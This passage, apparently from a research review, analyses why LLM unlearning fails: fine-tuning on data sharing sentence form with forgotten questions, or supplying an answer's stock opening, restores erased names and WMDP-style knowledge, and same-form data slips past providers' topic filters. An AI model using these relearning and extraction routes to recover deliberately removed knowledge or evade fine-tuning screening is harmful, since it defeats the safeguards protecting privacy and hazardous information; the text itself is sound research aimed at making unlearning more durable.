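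These runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small number of added ones. Yoon and colleagues repeated the unlearning with all the weights trainable, then fine-tuned the result either with LoRA or in full. The same-form set again beat the topic set in every combination. LoRA also restored the names faster than full fine-tuning, which surprised them because LoRA changes so few parameters.

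The speeds of LoRA and full fine-tuning are hard to compare because their learning rates differed by a factor of fifty ($10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning). LoRA normally needs a higher rate, so both settings are reasonable, but a step of one is not equivalent to a step of the other. A fairer comparison would stop both runs when the models had learned the relearning set equally well and then count the recovered names. The runs do show that fine-tuning with little compute is enough to recover names.

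The researchers also tried Phi-1.5B, a much smaller model. It couldn't answer some of the original target questions even before unlearning, so they chose others that it could answer. Fine-tuning on same-form questions brought back more and more of the forgotten names under all three methods.

Models trained to refuse did worse than these comparisons would suggest. Yoon and colleagues tested training on "I don't know" answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. Both methods made the names disappear earlier than gradient ascent or NPO did, but almost all the names came back within a few steps of training on the same-form set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO also recovered names, but consistently fewer.

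The difference arises because every example in the same-form set asks for a name and answers directly, which is the opposite of what refusal training taught. An auditor who ranked methods by how quickly the answers disappear would rank refusal training first.

### Harry Potter and a masked review article

Knowledge from ordinary training comes from many texts in many styles, so shared sentence form might matter less for it than for TOFU. Yoon and colleagues ran two tests on such knowledge.

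In the first, they applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7b, with Harry Potter fan chat and trivia as the forget set. Their ten target questions all begin "What is" and cover topics such as Harry's birthday and the significance of his scar. The topic set was BLUR's close text, which describes the characters in ordinary prose. For the same-form set, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers about other fictional worlds, on topics such as Frodo Baggins's birthday and the significance of Sherlock Holmes's magnifying glass. GPT-4o also graded the model's answers to the target questions on a scale from 0.1 to 1.

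The topic set had little effect, even though it leaks some of the answers. The same-form set raised the grades substantially, sometimes above those of the base model.

Recovered memories alone can't explain grades above the base model's, because the base model had not forgotten anything. Llama-2-7b is a text-completion model that was not trained to answer questions, and the same-form set gave it examples of short, direct answers, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning how to answer. The topic set's failure also suggests this. A model fine-tuned on text that gives Harry's birthday can still get a poor grade, so the grade depends on more than having the fact.

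Several of the target questions can also be answered plausibly without knowing Harry Potter. The same-form set gives the message of *The Lord of the Rings* as friendship and perseverance, and a model that gave the same answer for Harry Potter would do quite well. No retrained model exists for this test, but the researchers could have fine-tuned the base model on the questions about other worlds, which takes little compute, and compared its improvement with the unlearned model's.

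The WMDP test deals with this problem more directly. Its forget set consists of raw scientific articles, which differ completely in format from the evaluation questions, so a relearning set can resemble one without resembling the other. The researchers used gradient ascent to unlearn the articles from Zephyr-7B. They chose a few paragraphs from a review article about the enzymes ACE and ACE2 and wrote five questions about the content, such as which enzyme family the two belong to.

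One relearning set consisted of the sentences that contain the answers, with the important words replaced by nonsense. In these altered sentences, the enzymes belong to a family of "stalactites", and ACE is known for its role in the "orbital shear cascade protocol". The other set consisted of questions that resembled the evaluation questions but were about things like musical notes and star clusters. Neither set contains an answer. After about 24 steps, training on the altered sentences had restored the answers almost to the base model's level, while training on the imitation questions had restored much less.

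The set that matched the test format did worse, which is good evidence that the model isn't merely learning that format. The masked sentences also worked even though they stated falsehoods about ACE. A model that simply learned from them would have put ACE in the orbital shear cascade protocol.

But masking didn't remove the topic from the text, which still contains the name ACE, the abbreviations for its two human forms, and words such as "catalytic", "motif" and "ion". All five evaluation questions mention ACE, and none of the imitation questions do. Hu, Fu and colleagues' explanation by association therefore predicts the same result, because once the enzyme's name is likely again, so are the words that used to accompany it. Masking the enzyme names as well would have separated the two explanations. Instead, the test compares text that shares both form and some vocabulary with text that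 shares neither, using five questions.

### BLUR's tiers under the similarity score

Yoon and colleagues also used their score to measure how similar each relearning set in the BLUR benchmark is to the forgotten material. BLUR's results had seemed to favor topic as the explanation for recovery. The table gives the average score for each set.

| Benchmark | Close | Middle | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|
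| WMDP | 0.2244 | 0.2059 | 0.1771 |
| Harry Potter | 0.1894 | 0.1767 | 0.1818 |
| RWKU | 0.2250 | 0.2215 | 0.1883 |

They find that the similarity scores match the recovery results in two cases. On Harry Potter, the three texts are about equally similar to the target set, and they recovered about the same amount in the equal-step re-run. On RWKU, the celebrity text and the car-brand text have nearly the same similarity and had nearly the same effect. From this they infer that the apparent advantage of related topics in BLUR comes largely from sentence form.

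The differences are very small, so they support this conclusion only weakly. The largest gap within a benchmark is 0.047, compared with 0.216 between the two TOFU sets. On WMDP and RWKU, the order by similarity matches the order by topic, so both explanations predict the same ranking. They predict different rankings only on Harry Potter, where Lorem Ipsum scores 0.005 higher than the text about wizards and magic. A difference that small could easily come from sentence length.

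Every text in BLUR has a lower similarity score than TOFU's topic set, which scored 0.235 and recovered no names. If similarity on this scale determined recovery, none of the BLUR texts should have recovered anything, but some did. Either the scores are not comparable across benchmarks, which is likely given how strongly they depend on length, or something other than sentence form restored the answers. In both cases, the table is weak evidence that shared sentence form explains the recovery.

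### How far form explains the recovery

The TOFU experiment has one set that shares only the topic with the target questions and another that shares only their form, but it lacks a control set that shares neither. Other questions about the retained authors, such as their genres or awards, would fill this gap with almost no extra work. If training on those questions also restored the forgotten names, the recovery would come from training on any of the retained data, and shared form would explain less of it.

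This is a real possibility because gradient ascent can damage much more than the knowledge it targets. One of Yoon and colleagues' unlearned models scored only 0.10 on ROUGE-L for questions about authors it was supposed to retain. Fine-tuning such a model on anything from TOFU would repair its ability to answer TOFU questions, which might also bring back names that had survived unlearning.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, provide independent evidence on retained data. They unlearned TOFU authors from two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models for one pass on the retain set alone. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of the stored answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. The table shows their results on the 5 per cent split, which Yoon and colleagues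 also used. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | 1B before | 1B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.039 | 0.276 | 0.091 | 0.316 |
| GradDiff | 0.108 | 0.258 | 0.162 | 0.385 |
| NPO | 0.101 | 0.212 | 0.070 | 0.101 |
| RMU | 0.108 | 0.512 | 0.054 | 0.073 |

The retrained models did not change, while every unlearned model recovered some of the forgotten text. This confirms, on newer models and with a different measure, that data about other authors can restore forgotten answers. It doesn't show that shared sentence form is the reason. The retain set has 20 questions about each of 190 authors, so it includes questions with the same form as many of the forgotten ones, but also everything else the base model learned about those 190 authors.

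Some of the figures fit the idea of general repair. In the smaller model, gradient ascent had reduced utility almost to zero (0.002), and a pass over the retain set both restored the forgotten text and raised utility to 0.596. On the 1 per cent split, where gradient ascent had left utility at 0.594, fine-tuning on the retain set recovered none of the forgotten text, and extraction strength went from 0.187 to 0.185. RMU is the exception, because it left the smaller model's utility at 0.551 on the 5 per cent split yet showed the largest recovery in the table.

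Results also vary a lot between runs of one method. On the 10 per cent split, Chen and colleagues report that extraction strength rose from 0.056 to 0.291 in one RMU model after training on the retain set, but only from 0.035 to 0.039 in another of the same size. Yoon and colleagues' comparison needs repeating on several independently unlearned models to show how often the same-form set leads to more recovery, and how much more.

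Retained data can restore forgotten material even in models that don't process text. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular examples. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50 per cent to nearly 100. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026), the same work also found that data the model had not seen in its original training restored less.

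In the TOFU test, the base model had already learned every question in the same-form set, so a customer who fine-tunes on new questions of the same form might recover fewer names. Familiarity can't account for the whole result, though, since the base model had learned the topic set too. The two sets differ because unlearning had then suppressed the topic set along with the target questions, so fine-tuning on the topic set has to restore those answers first. Recovery was also strong in the Harry Potter and WMDP tests, which used newly written text. This suggests that familiarity isn't necessary, though those tests have weaknesses. Fine-tuning on name questions about newly invented authors would be a cleaner test.

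Some earlier results are hard to explain by shared sentence form. Hu, Fu and colleagues restored a novel's text with plain facts about its characters, and their German background text worked nearly as well on WMDP as the English version. In both cases the topic stayed the same and the wording changed. Shared form may be the main cause of recovery on TOFU's name questions, but anyone who calls it the main cause across benchmarks would have to explain these results too.

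*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why topic could matter. It uses a kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one text changes a model's predictions on another. The kernel may link text on a forgotten topic more strongly to answers that contain the forgotten knowledge than to answers that don't. Training on that text would then make the forgotten answers more likely, even if it included none of the deleted examples. The argument applies to gradient ascent and NPO but not to RMU. It shows that this effect is possible but not how large it would be. It also isn't specific to topic, because shared wording could create the same link.

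In knowledge-graph embeddings, unlearned facts clearly recover through the entities they concern. These models store facts as triples such as (Oslo, capital of, Norway) and give each entity and each relation its own list of numbers. The relation is the closest equivalent of sentence form, because many facts about different entities share it. Fazel and colleagues unlearned some facts and then continued training on other true facts, and the unlearned facts rose in the model's rankings again.

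To find out which numbers caused the rise, they copied one group at a time from the further-trained model into the unlearned one. For the three unlearning methods they tested, copying the numbers for the entities in the forgotten facts reproduced at least 95 per cent of the rise, while copying those for the relations reproduced at most 5.4 per cent.

According to Fazel and colleagues, forgotten facts return as a side effect of repairing the model's knowledge of related facts. To make a model forget a fact, an unlearning method changes the numbers that represent the fact's entities, which also makes the model worse at other true facts about them. Further training on those other facts moves the numbers back and restores the forgotten fact too. These models don't use sentences, so the parallel with language models is loose, but it suggests that the data most likely to restore a forgotten fact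 may depend on what the unlearning method damaged. If gradient ascent on TOFU mainly suppresses the stock phrasing of the answers, then training on questions that restore this phrasing would be most likely to bring the names back.

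## Why shared sentence form brings answers back

If unlearning on TOFU mainly suppresses the stock phrasing of the answers, the forgotten names should still be in the model and should be extractable without fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues tested this by separating each answer's phrasing from the name in it.

### Phrasing and fact

The stored answer about the author from Kuwait City opens with "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", continues with the birth date and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The name is the fact that the model should forget, so its tokens are keyword tokens. The nineteen words before it are stock phrasing that recurs, with variations, in answers about other authors, so their tokens are template tokens.

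The loss ratio compares how unlikely the two kinds have become:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{template}}{L_{keyword}}.$$

Each loss is the average of $-\log p$ over tokens of that kind, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token given the question and the correct words before it. If the template loss is 4 and the keyword loss is 0.1, the ratio is 40. A typical template token then has a probability of about 0.02, while a typical token of the name still has 0.90. In Yoon and colleagues' runs, the ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the template loss grew proportionally faster than the keyword loss.

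A high ratio alone doesn't show that a name survived. Losses of 20 and 5 give a ratio of 4, but at a loss of 5 each token of the name has a probability below 0.01. The ratio also means little at the very start, when both losses are close to zero and a small change in either can change the ratio a lot.

The unlearning objectives give some reason to expect the phrasing to go first. If $t$ is the template at the start of an answer and $k$ the keyword after it, then

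$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(k \mid x, t).$$

Gradient ascent can lower the sum by lowering either term. Yoon and colleagues point out that the target questions follow a rigid pattern and the answers repeat similar phrases, so the updates against that pattern reinforce one another. The names differ from author to author, so the updates against them get no such reinforcement.

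The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, then widens the gap. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the raw score of the correct token is $1 - p$, so it is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Once the probability of the answer's opening starts to fall, gradient ascent pushes the opening down much harder than it pushes the name.

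NPO has a different weakness. It weights each example according to the probability of the whole answer, so training on an answer nearly stops once its opening has become unlikely, even if the model is still as likely as before to give the name after that opening.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) similarly separates "structural" from "forget-specific" tokens, but it does so because applying the forgetting loss to structural tokens can damage the model's general language skills. Training with correct labels for every token substantially improved the trade-off between forgetting and retention, though such labels are rarely available.

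### Supplying the opening of the answer

In the template-injection test, Yoon and colleagues asked the unlearned model the target questions again but supplied the opening of each answer, so the model only had to add the name. It gave the right name in about 90% of cases throughout unlearning, even though it had largely stopped producing the openings on its own.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and recovery, because the researchers changed only the prompt, not the weights. The names can't have come from a relearning set, since there was none. With a correlation, some other property of the same-form set, such as the task it trains, could explain the recovery.

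The opening adds almost nothing to the facts in the question, so the model probably didn't infer the names from it. The retrained model had also learned the usual phrasing, but produced none of the ten authors' names in the control runs.

Template injection also suggests how fine-tuning on other authors could bring answers back. The same-form set contains many answers that begin with "The full name of the author is" or something close to it, so training on them could make the model more likely to produce that opening. The chance that the model gives a name is roughly the chance that it produces the opening multiplied by the chance that the name follows. If the name follows the opening about 90% of the time, each percentage point that fine-tuning restores to the opening's probability adds about 0.9 points to the chance of seeing the name.

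Answers in the topic set usually begin with the author's name instead. Fine-tuning on them trains the model to write the forgotten names repeatedly, but the model still recovered none of those names on the target questions. This result is expected if the missing part was the opening.

*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports something similar in models that process images as well as text. Models unlearned with NPO or with preference training towards refusals may still give the correct answer when given the words that lead up to it.

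What the opening supplies is less clear. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in the prompt. The key words before and after unlearning overlapped less when the model had forgotten the answer than when it had retained it. This drop in overlap was largest on a news data set, where it averaged 34.2 per cent across methods. Many of the TOFU openings repeat the author's birthplace and birth date just before the name, so they could work by returning the model's focus to those details.

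Two of the target answers help with this question because their openings contain no birthplace or date. The opening for Hina Ameen is only "The author's name is", and the one for Xin Lee Williams is only "The author's full name is". If the test used the same ten questions and failed on only one, at least one of these short openings must have worked. Repeating the test with short openings for all ten authors would give a clearer answer. Testing openings that never occur in TOFU, such as "Readers know this writer as", would show whether the stock phrasing is necessary or any opening that leads to a name is enough.

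Supplying the opening doesn't always bring back the rest. Hu, Fu and colleagues gave their unlearned models the first half of each Harry Potter passage, and the models still continued the passages poorly, so a suppressed opening can't explain that result.

A model that retains names in this way might also fail TOFU's full evaluation. The Truth Ratio compares right and wrong answers in the same format, so any loss of probability on the shared phrasing largely cancels out, and the preference for the right name remains. Yoon and colleagues used an easier test, judging forgetting by whether the name appeared in the reply.

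### What one step of fine-tuning does

Template injection shows that most of the names are still in the model, but it doesn't explain why training on other authors would restore the openings for these ten.

Let $L_T$ be the loss on the target answers, $L_R$ the loss on the relearning set and $\eta$ the step size. One step of gradient descent on the relearning set changes the parameters to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_R(\theta)$. Expanding the target loss around $\theta$ gives

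$$L_T(\theta') = L_T(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_T(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_R(\theta) + O(\eta^2).$$

For a small step, the target loss therefore changes by about minus the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the relearning set makes the target answers more likely, even though the set doesn't contain them.

Yoon and colleagues computed the unlearned model's average gradient on the target questions and measured its cosine similarity to the average gradient on each relearning set. They made the same comparison using the average hidden state at the last token (the vector of activations from which the model predicts the next token). Both similarities were substantially higher for the same-form set than for the topic set after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, consistent with the recovery results.

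The two measurements are not independent. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ the error signal that comes back from the layers above. For two tokens, the dot product of the gradients is

$$\langle \delta x^\top, \delta' x'^\top \rangle = (\delta \cdot \delta')(x \cdot x').$$

Similar hidden states therefore tend to produce similar gradients, provided that the error signals also agree.

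Chen and colleagues start from the same property, that fine-tuning can only change a weight if the new data activates that weight's input. They argue that if unlearning edits weights that forgotten text activates but retained text doesn't, later training on retained text will leave the edit in place. They use this idea to define a score that is high when unlearning changes weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

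Across 30 unlearned TOFU models, higher scores were associated with less recovery after fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain data. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. But the score mainly separates pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from methods that adjust all the weights a little. Among gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU on the smaller model, the averages show the opposite pattern, with NPO having the lowest score and the least recovery and RMU the highest score and the most. The score therefore does little to explain why one of these methods is more vulnerable than another.

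Cosine similarity also leaves out the size of the gradients, which matters in the formula above. The topic set probably has large gradients, because unlearning had just suppressed its answers, so a low cosine doesn't guarantee a small effect. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each parameter, which further weakens the link between cosine similarity and the size of the effect.

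*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, derives a similar alignment term for the expected change after a single step, but alignment alone did not predict recovery over a whole run. One unlearning method had positive alignment for several classes but relatively little recovery, while another had alignment close to zero and consistently more recovery.

The averaging in Yoon and colleagues' measurement is a more specific problem. The target loss is a weighted sum of template loss and keyword loss, so

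$$\nabla L_T \cdot \nabla L_R = w_t\, \nabla L_{template} \cdot \nabla L_R + w_k\, \nabla L_{keyword} \cdot \nabla L_R,$$

where $w_t$ and $w_k$ are the shares of the two kinds of tokens. Template tokens are more numerous in the longer answers, and averaging over the answers preserves what they have in common while much of what differs cancels out. The measured similarity could therefore come entirely from the template. That would fit the result of template injection, but it would mean that the similarity is no evidence that training on other authors strengthens the forgotten names themselves. Computing the gradient of the keyword loss separately would answer this.

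### Kernel analyses

The dot product of two gradients is the simplest form of a kernel. Two papers from 2026 build fuller theories on it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, from May, tracks the probability that a model's answer has some desired property. For unlearning, the property is that the answer doesn't reveal the forgotten fact. At each position in an answer, let $s$ be the probability that the complete answer will hide the fact, given the words so far. The contribution of that position to the change in the overall probability is proportional to

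$$P(\text{words so far}) \cdot s(1-s) \cdot (F_{rebound} + F_{drive}).$$

The driving force $F_{drive}$ comes from the new training data. It depends on whether the kernel links that data more strongly to next words that lead to hiding the fact or to those that lead to revealing it. The rebound force $F_{rebound}$ comes from the model's current distribution and resists the earlier training.

The first factor explains how a name can survive unnoticed. When the opening is very unlikely, changes to what follows it hardly affect the model's observable behavior. The second factor predicts that recovery starts slowly and accelerates, because $s(1-s)$ is about 0.01 when $s$ is 0.99 and 0.25 when $s$ is 0.5. Yoon and colleagues' figures fit this prediction, since most names came back between the first and second readings. The fit is weak support, though, because counting exact names can make a gradual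 change look sudden.

The theory also predicts that narrow training is easier to reverse. In its simplest version, when the model almost always hides the fact, the rebound force depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the next words that lead to hiding it. This sum is 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.01 if it uses 100 words equally often.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained models on safe replies with four levels of variety, from a single fixed template to many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe replies or on ordinary instructions. Models trained on less varied replies lost their safety training faster, even when compared with models that started at the same level of safety.

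This could help explain why refusal-trained models recovered almost all the names within a few steps, since refusals tend to be alike. This explanation depends on uniformity in the replies that replace the forgotten fact, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute recovery to uniformity in the forgotten questions and answers.

The theory assumes that the relative structure of the kernel stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. That assumption doesn't extend to pretraining, so the theory covers facts that a model learned by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, but not the knowledge that WMDP tests. The two forces are also too complex to compute in a large model, so the experiments can test only whether models behave as the theory predicts.

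Fazel and colleagues, writing in October, could compute the kernel directly, because the score of a fact in a knowledge-graph embedding depends on just three lists of numbers. In their first-order formula, recovery is the product of how much unlearning damaged the facts in the new training data and how strongly repairing that damage moves the forgotten fact. If either is zero, the formula predicts no recovery.

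They tested an extended version of this formula on 1,000 forgotten facts in a model unlearned with their own method. The correlation between predicted and actual recovery was 0.53. Recovery averaged 0.459 for the fifth of facts with the highest predictions and 0.003 for the fifth with the lowest. But the rank correlation was only 0.21, and the average prediction was slightly below zero, while the actual average was 0.159. The kernel, a much finer tool than average cosines in a language model, identified a group of facts at high risk, but it ordered the rest poorly and did not predict how much would return.

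Under their formula, questions about other authors can restore the forgotten names only if unlearning also damaged the answers to those questions, a condition that comparing gradient directions leaves out. Such damage seems likely in the gradient-ascent model that did badly on questions about retained authors, but less likely in models that kept their general abilities.

### Recovery in a network small enough to inspect

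In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in networks that don't process sentences. They trained two-layer networks to recognize whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies at least one of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause stands for a concept. The networks are small enough that researchers can read the stored clauses from the weights.

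The researchers erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent works as it does in language models. The task-vector method trains the network further on the clause and then subtracts the resulting change in weights. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the old one on only the other clauses.

They then fine-tuned each network on the other clauses for up to 60 epochs. The table shows how often a network could again recognize at least 80 per cent of the examples of the erased clause.

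| Erasure method | Clauses with no common variables | Clauses with some common variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause. The distilled networks had almost unrelated weights and rarely recovered. Shared variables made recovery more frequent, as the first-order account would predict, but they weren't necessary. All the clauses have the same logical form, including those in the "unrelated" examples, so the networks can't show whether shared form is necessary.

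Kodama and colleagues also tested whether recovery happened by chance or reversed the erasure. For each neuron, they compared the change in the clause's weights during recovery with the change during erasure. After fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, an average of 98 to 100 per cent of the movement in the erased clause's weights was parallel to the erasure. They concluded that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding, and left the reason for future work.

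The table clearly shows the recovery, but these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that it retraces the erasure. The vectors have only four to eight components, so even random directions would give an average of 30 to 40 per cent. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so almost any training would tend to move their weights together. Under the same fine-tuning, clauses that had not been erased showed figures between 77 and 99 per cent.

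### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In all these accounts, unlearning can leave information in the weights, and later training can restore access to it through parameters that old and new data share. The overlap consists of phrasing in Yoon and colleagues' account and of the numbers for individual entities in Fazel and colleagues'. Siddiqui and colleagues saw forgotten examples return in image classifiers, which have no phrasing, so suppressed templates can explain at most some of the cases in which forgotten information returns.

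Fine-tuning on only part of each same-form answer could test the template explanation. If that explanation is right, training on the phrasing, with the names left out of the loss, should recover nearly as many forgotten names as training on complete answers, while training on only the retained authors' names, with the phrasing already supplied, should recover few. If training on the names worked just as well, the recovery would have to come from a more general repair of the model's ability to recall names.

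Another experiment could protect the retained name questions during unlearning, so that the model still answers them as well as before. According to Fazel and colleagues' formula, fine-tuning on these questions should then do very little, because there would be no damage to repair. If the forgotten names still came back, the formula would be missing something important. If they did not, a high similarity score would be a poor warning sign unless the damage were also measured.

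Testing the prediction about narrow replies requires two models trained to refuse on the same forget set, one with a single refusal and the other with many differently worded ones. *Alignment Dynamics* predicts that the names return faster in the first model. The template explanation gives no reason to expect a difference, since both models have replaced the original openings.

RMU would be a useful case to test because it scrambles a model's activations instead of lowering the probability of particular words. Supplying the opening of the answer may therefore fail to produce the name. If fine-tuning on questions of the same form still restored the name, then this kind of recovery can happen even when unlearning hasn't suppressed the template.

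## What follows for topic filters and for the wording of forget sets

Yoon and colleagues use their results to warn companies that let customers fine-tune a model. If such a company rejected training data about the people or subjects in a forget set, data with the same sentence form but a different subject would still get through. They argue that rejecting this data too would hurt ordinary customers, while accepting it could let forgotten answers return.

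### Screening by topic and screening by form

Suppose a provider's filter drops every training example that names one of the ten forgotten TOFU authors. It removes questions about these authors' genres and awards, even though training on such questions restored no names in Yoon and colleagues' main experiment. It keeps questions that ask for other authors' full names, and training on those restored every forgotten name after unlearning with SCRUB.

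A topic filter can still be useful. It would have blocked the facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that restored passages of the novel in Hu, Fu and colleagues' experiment. It would also have blocked the BLUR text that reveals Harry's birthday.

Screening by sentence form would catch the name questions, but also a lot of ordinary data. For example, a clinic might fine-tune a model on questions about its records, such as "What is the full name of the patient born in Leeds, England on 03/11/1972?" It takes at most 28 character edits to turn this into the target question about the author from Kuwait City, and the longer question has 78 characters, so their similarity is at least 0.64. The same-form relearning set averaged only 0.451, so any threshold low enough to catch a typical example from that set would also catch the clinic's question. The Harry Potter target questions would cause even more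 false alarms, because they all begin with "What is".

A provider could set its filter to reject a file only when a large share of the examples match. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned on name questions alone, so their results don't show how much other data a customer could mix in before fine-tuning stopped restoring the names.

### What providers say they screen for

The screening that providers describe publicly looks for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Azure checks a customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. The job fails if any of this content exceeds a set severity. After training, Azure simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks deployment if it produces too much content of the same kinds. OpenAI's rejection message, which a customer quotes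 in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, refers to files with too many examples that violate the company's usage policies.

An invented novelist's name belongs to none of Microsoft's four categories, so these checks would probably accept both of the TOFU relearning sets. The checks also apply only to models that customers fine-tune through a provider. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Developers who publish a model's weights can't screen later fine-tuning.

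Even filters for harmful content can block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reports that Azure rejected violent examples that her organization needed to train a classifier. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer complains that the company rejected data that broke no rules. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. But a filter for sentence form would match far more ordinary data.

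Yoon and colleagues inferred their argument about filters from the recovery experiments, without building a filter or sending their data to a provider. The argument hardly needs testing for a filter that only matches names, because the same-form set doesn't contain the forgotten names. A filter that uses a language model to judge whether a file is risky might do better. Researchers could test this by mixing same-form files with ordinary customers' files and counting how many of each the filter rejects.

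A provider that tests the tuned model doesn't have to guess which data is dangerous. Microsoft already tests tuned models for harmful content. In the TOFU experiment, a provider that asked the ten target questions after every fine-tuning job would have noticed the returned names, whatever data had restored them. The provider could still miss facts that the model reveals only in answer to other questions.

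Topic is also a better guide to users' questions than to training data, because somebody who wants a forgotten fact usually has to indicate what it is about. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) screens questions by topic. A small separate model compares the meaning of each question with the forgotten material. If the two are close enough, the method changes the main model's activations to steer it away from the answer. The forgotten content stays in the weights, so Turani and colleagues intend the method for models available only through a provider's servers.

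### Rewording the questions before unlearning

Yoon and colleagues propose changing the forget set instead, using a method they call syntactic diversification. They ask GPT-4o for several paraphrases of each target question, with different phrasing and word order. They discard paraphrases that change the meaning, for example by altering a name or adding information, and use their similarity score to remove near-copies. Then they run unlearning on the remaining questions.

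One new question about the author from Kuwait City begins "Someone born in Kuwait City on September 8, 1956" and ends by asking who it was. The check on meaning doesn't seem to have been very strict, since one paraphrase says that an author "made waves in the literary world" and another calls an author prominent, but neither description is in the original questions. The stored answers kept their original wording, including the stock phrases.

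Rewording lowered the average similarity between the forgotten questions and the same-form relearning set from 0.451 to 0.224. With the original wording, fine-tuning quickly restored names even after many steps of unlearning by gradient ascent. With the new wording, fewer names came back, and they took longer. After 50 unlearning steps, none came back during fine-tuning. The model also needed fewer unlearning steps to stop giving the names.

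Supplying the opening of the answer gave a similar result. With the original wording, the model had produced about 90 per cent of the names throughout unlearning. With the new wording, it produced 30 per cent after 25 steps and none after that. If this test used the same ten questions, zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 per cent, but the difference from 90 per cent is too large to be chance.

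The loss ratio between stock phrasing and names approached 1 instead of continuing to rise. This is weaker evidence, because a ruined model can also have a ratio near 1. A model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4 on every token, and therefore a ratio of exactly 1.

Yoon and colleagues also tried Llama-3-8B as the paraphrasing model, and the resulting protection was nearly as good as with GPT-4o. They present this as a way to save money. It could also help with privacy, since a developer can run Llama locally instead of sending personal data to another company to delete it.

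### How much the model kept

Yoon and colleagues measured the knowledge the model retained after unlearning with each version of the forget set. Higher is better for all three scores, including the Truth Ratio, which they report in a form that rises as the model gives true answers more probability relative to false ones.

| Questions about | Forget set | ROUGE-L | Probability | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
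| Real authors | Original | 0.261 | 0.367 | 0.577 |
| Real authors | Reworded | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.608 |
| World facts | Original | 0.836 | 0.419 | 0.563 |
| World facts | Reworded | 0.858 | 0.417 | 0.557 |
| Retained invented authors | Original | 0.104 | 0.004 | 0.374 |
| Retained invented authors | Reworded | 0.405 | 0.060 | 0.473 |

They describe the improvement as consistent, though two of the scores for world facts fell slightly. The largest gains are on the retained authors, where the original wording had done the most damage. The harmonic mean of the nine scores, which is how TOFU combines them, is 0.03 for the original wording and 0.27 for the new one.

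These results are still poor. The model unlearned with reworded questions had a ROUGE-L score of 0.405 on the authors it was supposed to remember, little better than the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured for a plain Llama-2-7B that had never seen any TOFU answers.

Such broad damage could make forgetting look more durable than it is, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model unlearned with the original wording was even more damaged and still recovered the names. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the smaller number of unlearning steps. They don't say how many steps they used for the table, so the model with these scores may not be the one that resisted recovery after 50 steps.

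### The relearning set still matched the old wording

The relearning set was the same for both models, and it copied the form of the original questions. Its similarity to the new questions was 0.224, slightly lower than the 0.235 similarity between the topic set and the original questions, and the topic set restored no names. If names come back because of shared form, this relearning set should have failed on the reworded version whether or not the names were still in the model.

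In Yoon and colleagues' WMDP experiment, fine-tuning on text that resembled the forgotten article restored much more than fine-tuning on questions that resembled the test questions. This suggests that a model unlearned on paraphrases would be most vulnerable to data that resembles those paraphrases. A matched test would fine-tune the model on questions about retained authors written in each new wording, such as a question beginning "Someone born in Taipei".

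The existing test still provides some evidence. The answers in the relearning set used the stock openings, so fine-tuning probably made those openings more likely again, yet the names didn't come back. The mismatch doesn't affect the test that supplied the openings directly, because it needed no relearning set. Together, these results make it likely that rewording suppressed the names more than ordinary unlearning did. They don't show that the names would stay suppressed after fine-tuning on data that matches the new questions.

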